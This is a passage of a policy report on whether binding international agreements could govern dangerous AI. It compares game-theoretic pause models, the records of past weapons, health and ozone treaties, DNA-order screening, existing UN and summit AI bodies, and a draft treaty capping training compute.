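The thresholds are sensitive to assumptions. If racing carried a 5% risk of catastrophe instead of 15%, equal states would race until C reached 2.9 rather than 1.6. Roussel and colleagues take their 15% from surveys of AI researchers, whose answers vary widely. They also assume a single decision and only two states. They expect that more states would leave less room for a pause. The work has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on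 superintelligence.

The model can't establish what governments believe. As evidence that the perceived danger is rising, Roussel and colleagues cite open letters, opinion polls and the creation of national AI safety institutes between 2023 and 2025. These show concern, but they don't show that any government thinks a catastrophe would be several times worse than winning would be good. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also links cooperation to perceived danger, finding that adding catastrophic risks to a race model could create conditions for cooperation against the spread of dangerous AI.

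### Whether parallel action is enough

Parallel action, where each side adopts a measure for its own reasons, has support in theory. A large state that gains $2.5 billion from a measure that costs it $2 billion does not need a treaty to act. In a stag hunt, a visible step by one country may give the other enough confidence to follow. Many of the leading AI developers are also in the United States and China, so separate action by the two governments could cover much of frontier AI development.

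National action without joint rules works less well when a measure puts a country's firms at a disadvantage. Barrett describes this in pollution control, where countries that cut emissions raise their industries' costs and some production moves to countries that don't. A DNA supplier that screens its orders may likewise be slower or more expensive than one that doesn't, which gives both honest customers and attackers a reason to go elsewhere. A common binding rule would remove the advantage of not screening, as would a rule among major buyers to order only from firms that screen.

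Parallel action by two powers would also do little about DNA suppliers in other countries, and a small state that bears 5% of a pandemic's harm will rarely find expensive controls worthwhile on its own. Blomquist and colleagues add that when great powers act separately, each may see the other's measures as an attempt to get ahead and respond by racing. The case for binding rules is therefore strongest for measures that burden the country adopting them and mainly protect others.

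### Whether deterrence can replace agreement

States might get some of the same results through threats, without a treaty or an international body. A state could warn a rival that it will resume its own development, impose sanctions or sabotage data centres if the rival pushes ahead with dangerous AI.

Deterrence still requires each side to know what the other is doing and what would provoke a response. An agreement can establish both, and the threat of a response gives each side a reason to comply. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economics working paper, models two countries that pause development, each threatening to restart if it catches the other cheating. Mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each country, an open race 1.0, and a secret advance that goes unanswered 3.2. A 32% chance of being caught in time is enough to deter cheating, because the expected value of cheating is then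 also about 2.5 (0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2).

The threat weakens with time, however. In Gan's main example, a country six months behind initially needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so after two years the country would need less than six months to catch up. The leader has less time to notice and respond, which makes adequate monitoring more expensive. By month 19, monitoring costs more than the countries gain from cooperating. Gan chose these numbers for illustration, so they do not predict how long a real agreement would last.

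A threat to rejoin a race can also be too dangerous to carry out. When Gan assumes that a race would bring an 80% chance of catastrophe, the leader would at first rather let its rival advance than race again, so the rival has no reason to believe the threat. Deterrence is therefore least dependable when a race would be most dangerous, although safety research during the pause eventually makes the threat credible again.

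It is weaker still against terrorists and other private attackers. A threat against Beijing or Washington does not deter a person using a downloaded model in a third country, and it may be impossible to tell which model that person used. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States instead make itself more resilient and develop ways to counter hostile military uses of AI, without trying to win the race or slow it. Resilience reduces the damage from dangerous AI but does not prevent such AI from being built.

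### Abuse of power and bad rules

An international body that could inspect laboratories and punish states might misuse its powers. The countries that controlled it could hold back competitors, or its inspectors could pass on commercial secrets. Barrett doubts world government more generally, because peoples want different things, no voting system combines their wishes perfectly, and any such government would favour some groups over others. Blomquist and colleagues are concerned that safety requirements could hinder poorer countries' development and leave the main decisions to a few powerful states.

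Binding rules do not require a world government, though. States can accept a legal duty without creating an inspection agency, and they can usually leave a treaty. A body that only checked whether DNA suppliers screen their orders would have far less power to abuse than one that licensed AI models. Countries can also keep power dispersed by leaving a task to a regional body instead of a global one. Todd Sandler's chapter, another written for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods, considers when they should.

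The right to withdraw protects a state from an abusive international body, but it also lets the state leave as soon as a rule becomes inconvenient. A narrow mandate limits the body's power, but it may not cover the next danger. The objection about concentrated power is therefore much stronger against a general AI authority with broad powers to inspect and punish than against specific rules. Power could also become concentrated without an agreement, since the winner of a race to superintelligence could gain power that no other state had consented to.

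A poor rule can also last too long. Barrett gives the example of the health regulations in force during the 2003 SARS outbreak, which required countries to report only plague, cholera and yellow fever. China was bound by them but had no legal duty to report SARS. A treaty that listed particular dangerous DNA sequences might become outdated in the same way if AI tools helped people design new ones.

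Review dates would help keep rules from becoming outdated, as would specifying the result a firm must achieve and leaving the method open. Voluntary standards can also be hard to change. No law requires the QWERTY keyboard, but people keep using it because they have already learned it, even though some economists think a different layout would be better. Changing a common practice takes coordination, as when Sweden switched from driving on the left to the right in 1967. An international body could organise that kind of change, provided its members had agreed in advance on how to amend the rules.

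## The record of past agreements on weapons and disease

States have tried to control weapons and epidemics together, with measures ranging from exchanging information to sending inspectors. The results are the most direct evidence of whether strong international rules work better than countries acting separately.

### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) took effect in 1975. Its members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological agents in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. The ban depends on purpose because a vaccine factory and a weapons plant can grow the same organism. CBW Events (2025), which publishes daily reports from the treaty's meetings, counted 189 members after Comoros and Kiribati joined that year.

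A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where China, Russia and the other three permanent members can each veto a response. Members are also supposed to submit a yearly declaration about their laboratories and unusual outbreaks, but nobody has the job of checking whether the declarations are true. CBW Events reports that 117 members had submitted one for 2025, a record for the sixth year running, and 72 had not.

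The Soviet Union broke the ban on biological weapons from the beginning, even though it was one of the three governments that kept the treaty's official documents. It set up Biopreparat, nominally a civilian drug organisation, as part of a weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. American officials suspected a weapons accident but had no right to visit the site, and the dispute lasted until President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible.

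Inspections might have discouraged the cheating as well as exposed it. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, believed for years that the United States had a similar programme, and changed his mind only after touring American sites in 1991. If his superiors believed the same, the lack of inspections helped to sustain the Soviet programme. But they may have wanted the weapons regardless of what the United States had, in which case visits to American laboratories would have changed little.

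Inspectors with enough power can uncover a biological weapons programme, as they did in Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors could go almost anywhere in the country. They found that Iraq had imported far more material for growing bacteria than its hospitals could use, and in 1995, after four years of inspections, the government admitted to having had an offensive programme. Few governments would accept such inspections unless they had lost a war.

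American officials believe some states still violate the BWC. Radio Free Asia's *North Korea continues to pursue covert biological weapons program* (2025) quotes a State Department assessment that North Korea has a "dedicated, national-level offensive" programme. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the same document raises concerns about research in Russia and Iran. The BWC has no inspections, so other governments have no agreed way to confirm or dismiss these charges.

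Even so, few states seem to have built biological weapons. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) gives the treaty a major share of the credit. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, instead attributes this restraint to the weapons being unpredictable, hard to deploy and liable to infect the side that uses them. We can't test which explanation is right, because we can't observe the past fifty years without the treaty. If Lewis is right, the good record among states is weak evidence of how terrorists would behave, since they may not care whom they infect.

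### Attempts to add verification

In the 1990s, BWC members began negotiating a binding protocol that would have added declarations and laboratory visits. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that visits would not catch a determined cheat and could expose the secrets of drug companies and biodefence programmes. The other members did not go ahead without the United States, although they could have.

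The American objection has some merit. Georgetown Security Studies Review notes that weapons work often looks the same as legitimate research and involves commercial secrets. Lewis recalls that officials once considered restrictions on breweries, because a weapons programme can also use brewing equipment.

Judging suspected weapons sites from a distance is also dangerous. In 1998 the United States bombed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan after satellite images and soil samples seemed to link it to weapons. Lewis counts this as a biological case, although American officials said at the time that they suspected an ingredient of nerve gas. Either way, a visit to the factory might have prevented the mistake.

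The current attempt at reform began in 2022, when members set up a working group with a mandate to develop measures, "including possible legally binding measures" (quoted in Littlewood and Lentzos, 2024). By the end of the group's August 2026 session, delegates had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5% of a final report's text. They had five days of negotiation left, in December.

Agreement is further off than that percentage suggests. Members can still withdraw from every paragraph if they fail to agree on the whole, and the disputed parts are among the most important. CBW Events reports that the American delegation questioned the words "legally-binding" in the passages on verification in August, and that Iran and Russia had objected in earlier sessions. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes another dispute, over exports. Some states want easier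 access to biological materials and technology, while others want to keep the right to refuse sales that might help a weapons programme.

Success in December would not create inspections. As The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026) explains, the draft proposed another working group to develop verification measures. The conferences that review the treaty meet only every five years or so, with the next two due in 2027 and 2032, so an inspection system is probably years away even if the talks go well. If they fail, according to Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, "the whole process risks imploding".

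The working group decides by consensus, so one government can block it. In December 2025, Russian objections reduced the annual meeting of BWC members to a single day of procedure. About a dozen delegations spoke, and none explicitly supported Russia, according to CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025). UN-backed talks on autonomous weapons, which can attack without human control, also require consensus. In November 2026 they ended with an agreement to continue for two more years, although campaigners said most countries supported work on a treaty (WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026)).

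The United States surprised the other BWC members in September 2025, when Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the treaty by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, urges members to use the political opportunity and worry less about the proposal's details.

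The United States gave few details. The Trench, whose author has attended BWC meetings for 29 years, points out that Trump spent less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech on the subject and that no working paper followed. In December, American officials held a lunchtime event in Geneva. Their flyer, UNODA's *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), included the question "What exactly is AI?" Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, suggested that AI could help governments fill in their declarations, flag worrying research and monitor supply chains. On verification, he said only that AI could "possibly support eventual verification measures", and he did not explain how.

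AI could make the existing declarations more useful, for example by comparing them with published research. Georgetown Security Studies Review supports this kind of use but opposes letting AI judge whether a state has complied. The larger difficulty is that declarations can be incomplete. A government that hides a laboratory will leave it out of its declaration, and analyzing the declaration alone will not reveal it.

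### Inspection of chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires members to declare and destroy their chemical weapons and forbids them to make more. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), with about 500 staff in The Hague, sends inspectors to watch the destruction and to visit commercial plants that handle chemicals with possible weapons uses. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has a support office with a handful of staff and no inspectors.

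Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons. The United States destroyed the last of these in July 2023, 11 years after the treaty's final deadline. The convention is the clearest success of the agreements considered here, though that total includes only weapons that governments declared.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, after a nerve gas attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. It handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) later found that its air force had kept using chemical weapons. Russia and China vetoed UN sanctions in 2017. In 2021 the OPCW's members suspended Syria's voting rights, the first time they had done this to any member, but the penalty came years after the attacks and had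 little effect on the government.

Russia announced in 2017 that it had destroyed its entire stockpile of chemical weapons. The next year, attackers used the Soviet-designed nerve agent Novichok against a former Russian spy in England. Dutch and German intelligence agencies say that Russian troops in Ukraine now routinely use tear gas and the choking agent chloropicrin, but the Kremlin denies this (IDSA (2025)). Other countries have responded mainly with their own sanctions. Britain, for instance, sanctioned seven Russian scientists and two laboratories in July 2026, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks* (2026). *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns* (Hernández and Quinn, 2022) reports that the US government has also accused Iran and Myanmar of failing to keep their commitments.

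More breaches of the Chemical Weapons Convention are known than of the BWC, but this doesn't show that the chemical treaty works less well. The OPCW can collect samples and name a culprit, whereas no standing body does this for biological weapons, so chemical violations are more likely to come to light. Inspection did not, however, stop a government that was willing to be caught and had an ally on the Security Council.

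China has admitted hundreds of OPCW inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. It also gets a benefit that most members do not, because the treaty requires Japan to destroy the chemical weapons its army abandoned in China in 1945. No country has ever used the treaty's strongest power, a "challenge inspection" of any location at short notice, so China's openness at commercial plants is weak evidence of what it would allow at a site with military secrets.

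Chemical weapons are also easier to inspect than biological ones. An army needs tonnes of a chemical weapon, and rebuilding a destroyed stockpile takes large plants and a long time, whereas a biological stockpile can grow again from a small sample. Inspectors therefore learn much less from confirming that a freezer is empty than from confirming that 1,000 tonnes of nerve agent are gone.

### Duties to report outbreaks

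The International Health Regulations cover disease whatever its origin. WHO's members rewrote them after the 2003 SARS outbreak because the old list of three reportable diseases did not include SARS. Since 2007, governments have had 48 hours to assess a worrying outbreak and another 24 to notify WHO if it could become an international emergency. The regulations provide for no inspectors or penalties.

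Governments have sometimes followed the rules. The United States and Mexico reported a new influenza to WHO in April 2009, within weeks of the first known cases, and Mexico lost a great deal of trade and tourism as a result.

China's reporting of COVID-19 was slower. WHO learned of the outbreak on 31 December 2019 from a notice on the website of Wuhan's health authority. It asked Beijing for information the next day and received an answer on 3 January. Chinese laboratories had decoded the virus's genome by about 2 January, but other countries saw it only on 11 January, when a team in Shanghai published it. If infections doubled every four days, they would have grown almost fivefold in those nine days. WHO could ask for more information, but it had no power to make China provide it or to send investigators without China's permission.

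When WHO declared an emergency on 30 January 2020, it recommended against restricting travel, but many other governments restricted it anyway. The regulations allow stricter measures only if a government has scientific or public health reasons for them, and lawyers disagree about how many of the border closures that followed met this test.

Such closures also discourage honest reporting. In November 2021, South African scientists announced the Omicron variant within days of identifying it, and dozens of countries banned flights from southern Africa. The next government to find a new variant will remember this. When countries have a duty to report but face no penalty for silence and receive no compensation for reporting, a country that reports must accept losses for a warning that mainly protects others.

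WHO's members amended the International Health Regulations in 2024, adding a higher alert level, the "pandemic emergency". The changes bound every member that did not reject them in time, the arrangement Barrett recommends for weakest-link problems. The United States rejected them in July 2025, citing sovereignty. The automatic rule brought in countries with no strong view but could not bind a large country that objected.

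The WHO Pandemic Agreement, which members adopted in May 2025, covers preparation and vaccine sharing. It explicitly gives WHO no power to order lockdowns or vaccinations. The United States had stopped negotiating in January 2025, when Trump ordered its withdrawal from WHO, and left a year later.

Countries cannot join the agreement yet because one annex is unfinished. The annex would set the terms on which countries share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens, and what they receive in return. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reports that richer countries want users to have anonymous access to the genetic data. Poorer countries object that they could then hand over data without a guarantee of getting the vaccines that companies make from it.

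In May 2026 the negotiators asked for up to another year (Africa Global Village, *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*, 2026), and they were still negotiating on 18 September (WHO, *Member States advance negotiations on pathogen access and benefit-sharing*, 2026). Once they finish, 60 countries must ratify the agreement before it takes effect, so almost seven years after COVID-19 appeared, no new treaty is in force.

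### Trade measures and the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, an environmental treaty, is the standard example of a global agreement that worked. Every UN member has ratified it, and together they have phased out about 99% of the ozone-damaging chemicals it covers.

Its restrictions on trade with outsiders meant that a country that refused to join could no longer buy these chemicals from members or sell to them, and its remaining market shrank as more countries joined. This directly addresses the weakest-link problem because it removes the gain from being the last holdout. Aid to poorer countries that joined removed their main reason to refuse.

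Members treated breaches in a similar way. In the mid-1990s, Russia said it could not stop production on time. The other members restricted its exports of the chemicals, donors paid to close its factories, and production ended in 2000.

In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. Without needing China's consent, they used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace about half of the increase to eastern China. Chinese officials inspected factories and punished offenders, and by 2019 emissions had fallen most of the way back to their earlier level. An enforceable rule thus changed what happened inside China, though it helped that the illegal producers were private firms the government had no stake in protecting.

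Complying with the protocol was also unusually cheap. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in the 1980s that controls would cost the country about $21 billion over the long term and bring benefits of more than $1 trillion, even if nobody else acted. The treaty and its trade measures were useful because they brought in countries that would not have gained from cutting these chemicals on their own.

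### Who checks orders for DNA

The purchase of DNA is the easiest step to check on the path from an AI model's advice to an engineered pathogen. Firms that screen orders compare each one with a database of sequences from dangerous organisms. If they find a match, staff check who the customer is and why they want the DNA. They can then fill the order, refuse it or inform the authorities.

Most of this screening began voluntarily. Leading firms formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed on a common procedure. By the usual estimate, its members account for roughly 80% of the market. They include GenScript, which does much of its manufacturing in China. This is a considerable achievement for a voluntary standard, since firms that skip screening can charge less. But an attacker can still choose among several suppliers in the remaining 20%.

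Governments have added much less than the danger might suggest:

| Place | Rule | Status |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Policy of 2024 tying federal research money to the use of suppliers that screen | Under revision; replacement overdue |
| Britain | Government guidance of 2024 | Voluntary |
| European Union | Compulsory screening in the draft Biotech Act | Proposed in December 2025 |
| China | Biosecurity Law of 2021: buyers must register listed equipment and biological agents, and individuals may not buy them | Binding, but the law sets no general duty to screen DNA orders |

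The American policy has been in doubt since May 2025, when Trump ordered a new version, due that August. A year later it had still not appeared, according to a Washington Post report that a Russian technology site summarises in *США усиливают биобезопасность из-за риска применения ИИ для создания патогенов* (2026). The White House biosecurity team, which had about 30 people at the end of Biden's presidency, had also shrunk, and at times no official worked on the subject full-time. The American rules were already four months late when DiNanno recommended better DNA screening in Geneva.

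The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats* describes the administration as now reviving its biosecurity work. Until it finishes, the United States, the largest market, will have barely tried national action against this risk, which weakens any claim that such action has failed. However, even a complete American law would not cover foreign suppliers.

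Tests suggest that existing screening is also easy to evade. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with the FBI's approval, sent disguised orders for pieces of a dangerous virus to 38 suppliers, and 36 filled them. The pieces were harmless by themselves. A team led by Microsoft reported in 2025 that AI tools could redesign harmful proteins so that screening software often missed them. After repairs, the software caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. Companies made the repairs through months of private cooperation, without a treaty, but the repairs protect only the customers of firms that install them.

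Many firms also share no information about refused customers, so a buyer can divide an order among several of them. Some laboratories own machines that make DNA on site, and no supplier sees what those machines produce. A law that covered only mail-order firms would push careful attackers towards the machines as the machines improve.

DNA screening resembles the Montreal Protocol more than the BWC in one respect, because firms sell DNA across borders. Governments could refuse imports from suppliers that don't screen, or fund only research that buys from those that do, and they could test compliance by placing dummy orders. None of this requires access to a foreign military laboratory. These measures wouldn't work for a downloadable AI model, which crosses borders without passing through customs and may be free.

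### How the cases compare

| Agreement | How others check | Cost of a breach | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BWC | Unchecked declarations | Complaint to the Security Council | Few known programmes; a huge secret one in the Soviet Union |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Routine inspections; investigations | Loss of voting rights; referral to the UN | All declared stockpiles destroyed; use in Syria and, allegedly, Ukraine |
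| International Health Regulations | WHO can ask questions | None | Prompt reports in 2009; slow ones in 2019–20 |
| Pandemic Agreement | Not in force | Not in force | Annex unfinished |
| Montreal Protocol | Declarations; air samples | Trade restrictions; loss of aid | About 99% phased out |
| Voluntary DNA screening | Almost none | None, beyond reputation | Most of the market covered; easy to evade |

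The agreements with real checks and penalties have had better results, which supports claim 4. However, six cases can't establish that the checks caused the results, and there is no comparison group of similar countries without each treaty. In a larger review in 2022, Steven Hoffman and colleagues combined 224 studies of treaties and concluded that most treaties had failed to produce their intended effects, except in trade and finance. Of the treaty design features they examined, only enforcement seemed able to make the other treaties more effective. These findings also support claim 4, and they favor the fourth degree of governance, binding rules with inspection and penalties, over the third, binding rules alone.

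States also tend to make agreements that require them to give up little they still want. President Richard Nixon gave up American biological weapons in 1969, three years before the BWC, so the treaty required almost nothing more of the United States. Congress had ordered the destruction of most American chemical weapons in 1985, long before the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Soviet Union still wanted its biological weapons when it signed the BWC, and it cheated. Lewis adds that the nuclear agreements of the Cold War followed the Cuban Missile Crisis, which frightened both sides. He sees no such shared fear about AI today, and thinks that each additional participant makes agreement harder.

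On this reading, treaties mostly record what governments have already decided to do, and the major powers would agree to a strong AI treaty only once they needed little persuading. The Montreal Protocol is the best evidence against this bleak view, because its trade measures brought in reluctant countries. DNA screening is cheap enough that a similar approach might work. But limits on frontier AI would require governments to give up something they still badly want, which puts them closer to the Soviet Union's position on biological weapons in 1972 than to that of the United States.

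## Design studies of international AI bodies and of verification

A government willing to limit its own AI industry would still want to know what it was joining and how it could tell whether others were complying. Today's international AI bodies can advise governments and compare test results, but they cannot carry out inspections. Stronger bodies exist only as proposals, so most of the evidence on whether they could work comes from design studies of what an agreement would contain and what an inspector could see.

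### Bodies that already exist

At the first AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, declared that AI could cause catastrophic harm. In Seoul the next year, 16 companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), promised to publish plans for handling severe risks. The summits have no way to enforce promises made by companies or countries. At the Paris summit in February 2025, China signed the closing statement but the United States and Britain did not.

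The summits did lead to a network of government institutes that test AI models. Nine countries and the European Union launched it in November 2024, without China, and it is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. AISI and CAISI, which tested the Chinese open models, both belong to it. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, Finlay (2026) calls the network one of the summits' most tangible results. Its members share testing methods, but the network cannot make a company hand over a model.

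The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) sets out the powers of the UN's two AI bodies, a scientific panel and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality. Each year they summarise existing research in a report that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so they can describe a danger but not tell governments how to respond. The Dialogue lasts up to two days and produces a summary written by its two chairs. Neither body may deal with military AI, and the Assembly may reconsider both in its session beginning in September 2027.

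The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* compares the UN's scientific panel on AI with its climate panel, which takes six or seven years to complete each assessment and lets governments approve its summaries. The AI panel is faster and more independent, but governments may find it easier to ignore conclusions they had no part in approving. Four of its members work mainly for large American technology companies.

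The panel published its first report in July 2026. According to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*, the report found that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%. Rules that bound both countries would therefore cover 90% of that computing power. The report also found that most other countries lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. Those countries could therefore supply few inspectors to a stronger international body.

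| Body | Members | Powers | Degree of governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits | Vary; China has taken part | Joint statements; companies' promises | Exchange of information; some voluntary standards |
| Network of AI institutes | Nine countries and the EU at its launch, without China | Joint testing and shared methods | Exchange of information; some voluntary standards |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts, including two Americans and two Chinese | Yearly report | Exchange of information |
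| UN Global Dialogue | All UN members | Discussion and a chairs' summary | Exchange of information |

The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI is a treaty, but it concerns human rights and democracy and excludes national defence, and China has not signed it. China promotes its own World AI Cooperation Organization.

Even these modest UN bodies have met growing opposition. The General Assembly created them without a vote in August 2025, then appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. An American diplomat said that "AI governance is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate" (AP, 2026). In November, a UN committee approved another resolution supporting both bodies by only 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports objections from the European Union as well as the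 United States. China voted in favour, according to the Russian news agency TASS.

That second vote makes opposition to the panel itself look greater than it was. Russia had drafted the text, and Western governments objected most to its passages on sharing technology, according to CNews, a Russian technology site. European countries had voted for the panel in February.

### A certifier or an inspectorate

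A stronger body could set standards and certify those that meet them. Finlay offers civil aviation as a model. In 1944, governments founded the International Civil Aviation Organization, which replaced a patchwork of national rules and, in her view, helped make flying safer. The organisation audits national regulators, not airlines, and leaves enforcement to its members. The United States, for example, can stop airlines from adding American routes if their home country's regulator does not meet the organisation's standards.

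In 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an international body that would certify each country's regulation of AI. Members would refuse imports that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips. This resembles how the Montreal Protocol brought in reluctant states. It might work for chips and paid AI services, though not for free downloadable models.

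OpenAI's leaders suggested in May 2023 that projects to build superintelligence would eventually need an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries without nuclear weapons are not diverting uranium or plutonium to make them. The agency's record is mixed. Before 1991, Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while inspectors visited the sites it had declared. The treaty behind the inspections lets five powers, including the United States and China, keep nuclear weapons and does not require them to open all their facilities to inspectors. An AI inspectorate would have to start with the United States and China, because they have most of the computing power.

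### A draft treaty against superintelligence

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit whose researchers think superintelligence built with present methods could wipe out humanity. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. They argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify the halt. They acknowledge major drawbacks: people would lose the benefits of better AI, the United States would lose its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and governments could abuse their new powers. Someone who thinks extinction is far less likely than 10% could reasonably find these drawbacks too great.

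The draft treaty limits the number of calculations used to train a model. Training runs of up to 10²² calculations would need no permission, those between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and larger ones would be illegal. The limit is low enough that nobody could legally train DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations) or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10²⁴) again, although anyone can already download both models.

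Enforcing the ceiling would require controlling AI chips. Governments would first locate existing chips through sales records, electricity use, intelligence and inspections, and move them into monitored data centres. They would also track new chips from the few factories that make them. Inspectors would then check that the chips were running existing models, not training forbidden ones. At first, inspectors would probably need continuous physical access, because tamper-resistant devices that could run these checks from inside a chip still need development.

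The treaty would bar anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performed 5 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, together they would take about four years to reach the treaty's ceiling on calculations.

The United States and China would form the first Executive Council, and other states with influence over AI could join it later. Scher and colleagues want a small council so that it can change the rules quickly. They also let each country check on the other with its own intelligence services. They include both countries because an American pause alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If both paused without enforcement elsewhere, another country would reach the frontier in perhaps a couple of years.

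The six-month estimate is consistent with most measurements of how far open models, many of them Chinese, trail closed ones. This makes it good evidence for the first half of claim 5, that China is indispensable. The second estimate is more speculative, and it implies that two countries could start the arrangement but not maintain it alone.

Other countries may not welcome rules written by the United States and China. In allAfrica's *Global Push for AI Governance Amid Warnings of 'Catastrophic Harm'*, Estonia's ambassador Rein Tammsaar, who co-chaired the first Global Dialogue, says developing countries worry that they may never catch up. A ceiling on training would legally prevent them from doing so. Scher and colleagues would offer countries that join access to computing power for permitted uses, and would use sanctions and export controls against those that stay out or cheat. As a last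 resort, members could disrupt a forbidden project, though they seem unlikely to do that to the United States or China, since both have nuclear weapons.

Scher and colleagues accept that no government is ready to sign. They therefore propose moving in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building and then tightening the rules as political support grows. The incident channel that the United States and China have agreed to set up would fit the first stage.

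Gan describes a slower plan from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The two powers would agree in 2029 not to race, pause in 2035 when AI matched the best human experts, and resume in 2040. Scher and colleagues think it would be dangerous to wait until AI is that capable. Once a model can cause a catastrophe, limiting training is not enough, and governments must also control who runs the model and for what, which requires far more intrusive checks.

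### Why a limit on computing power weakens

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer calculations. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the number needed falls by a factor of three each year:

calculations needed after t years = calculations needed today ÷ 3ᵗ

At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ calculations to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years. Training it would then need no permission under the draft, unless the council had lowered the thresholds. A single discovery can also reduce the calculations needed suddenly. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut them by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. For this reason, the draft treaty restricts research as well as chips.

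Gan models a pause in which both countries keep building data centres, and shows that a limit can weaken even if research methods stay the same. In the model, computing power doubles every six months, but research capacity doubles only once a year because extra chips bring diminishing returns. A country that starts to cheat after two years has 16 times the computing power and four times the research capacity it had when the pause began.

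That leaves inspectors less time. In the model, they have the same chance of finding cheating each month. To deter cheating, that chance must be at least 0.383 divided by the number of months the country that is behind needs to catch up. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 times the monthly chance, while the pause is worth 1.5 more to each than a race.

| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Longest average time inspectors can take to find cheating, in months | Cost of monitoring to each country |
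|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 31 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 27 | 1.01 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 22 | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 19 | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 15 | 1.80 |

By month 24, monitoring costs more than the 1.5 that the pause is worth. In this example, a 32% chance of being caught in time is enough to deter a country, so the average time to find cheating can be longer than the catch-up time. Governments might want better odds when the stakes are this high. To catch 90% of cheats in time, monitoring would have to be six times as intense from the start and would cost about 5.2, more than three times what the pause is worth.

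The results depend heavily on the costs and benefits that Gan chose. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the workable period from 19 months to almost 32, while doubling it prevents the agreement from starting. If computing power doubled every three months, the period would shrink to 11 months. If both countries also committed to the same verified safety research, cooperation would be worth more to each and could last about 25 months, which is less than half of the five-year pause in the AI Futures Project's plan.

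In this model, a cheating country catches up faster over time only because computing power grows. A treaty that also capped the total number of chips would remove that problem. Scher and colleagues considered going further and dismantling chips and chip factories, after which a cheating country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against it so that people could keep using existing AI.

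An agreement is also harder to sustain between evenly matched rivals. A country that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader needs only 4.4 months to catch up. At Gan's starting cost, no agreement between the two would be possible. China's much smaller share of the largest supercomputers may therefore make a pause easier to police now than later.

The United States can also lengthen the catch-up time on its own. In Gan's model, halving the rate at which the leader's advances reach the follower, for example through better security at AI companies, adds about three months. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, as export controls on chips might do, adds just over one month. These gains support critics of claim 4, who prefer national measures, but they are small compared with a pause of several years.

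### Checking what researchers do

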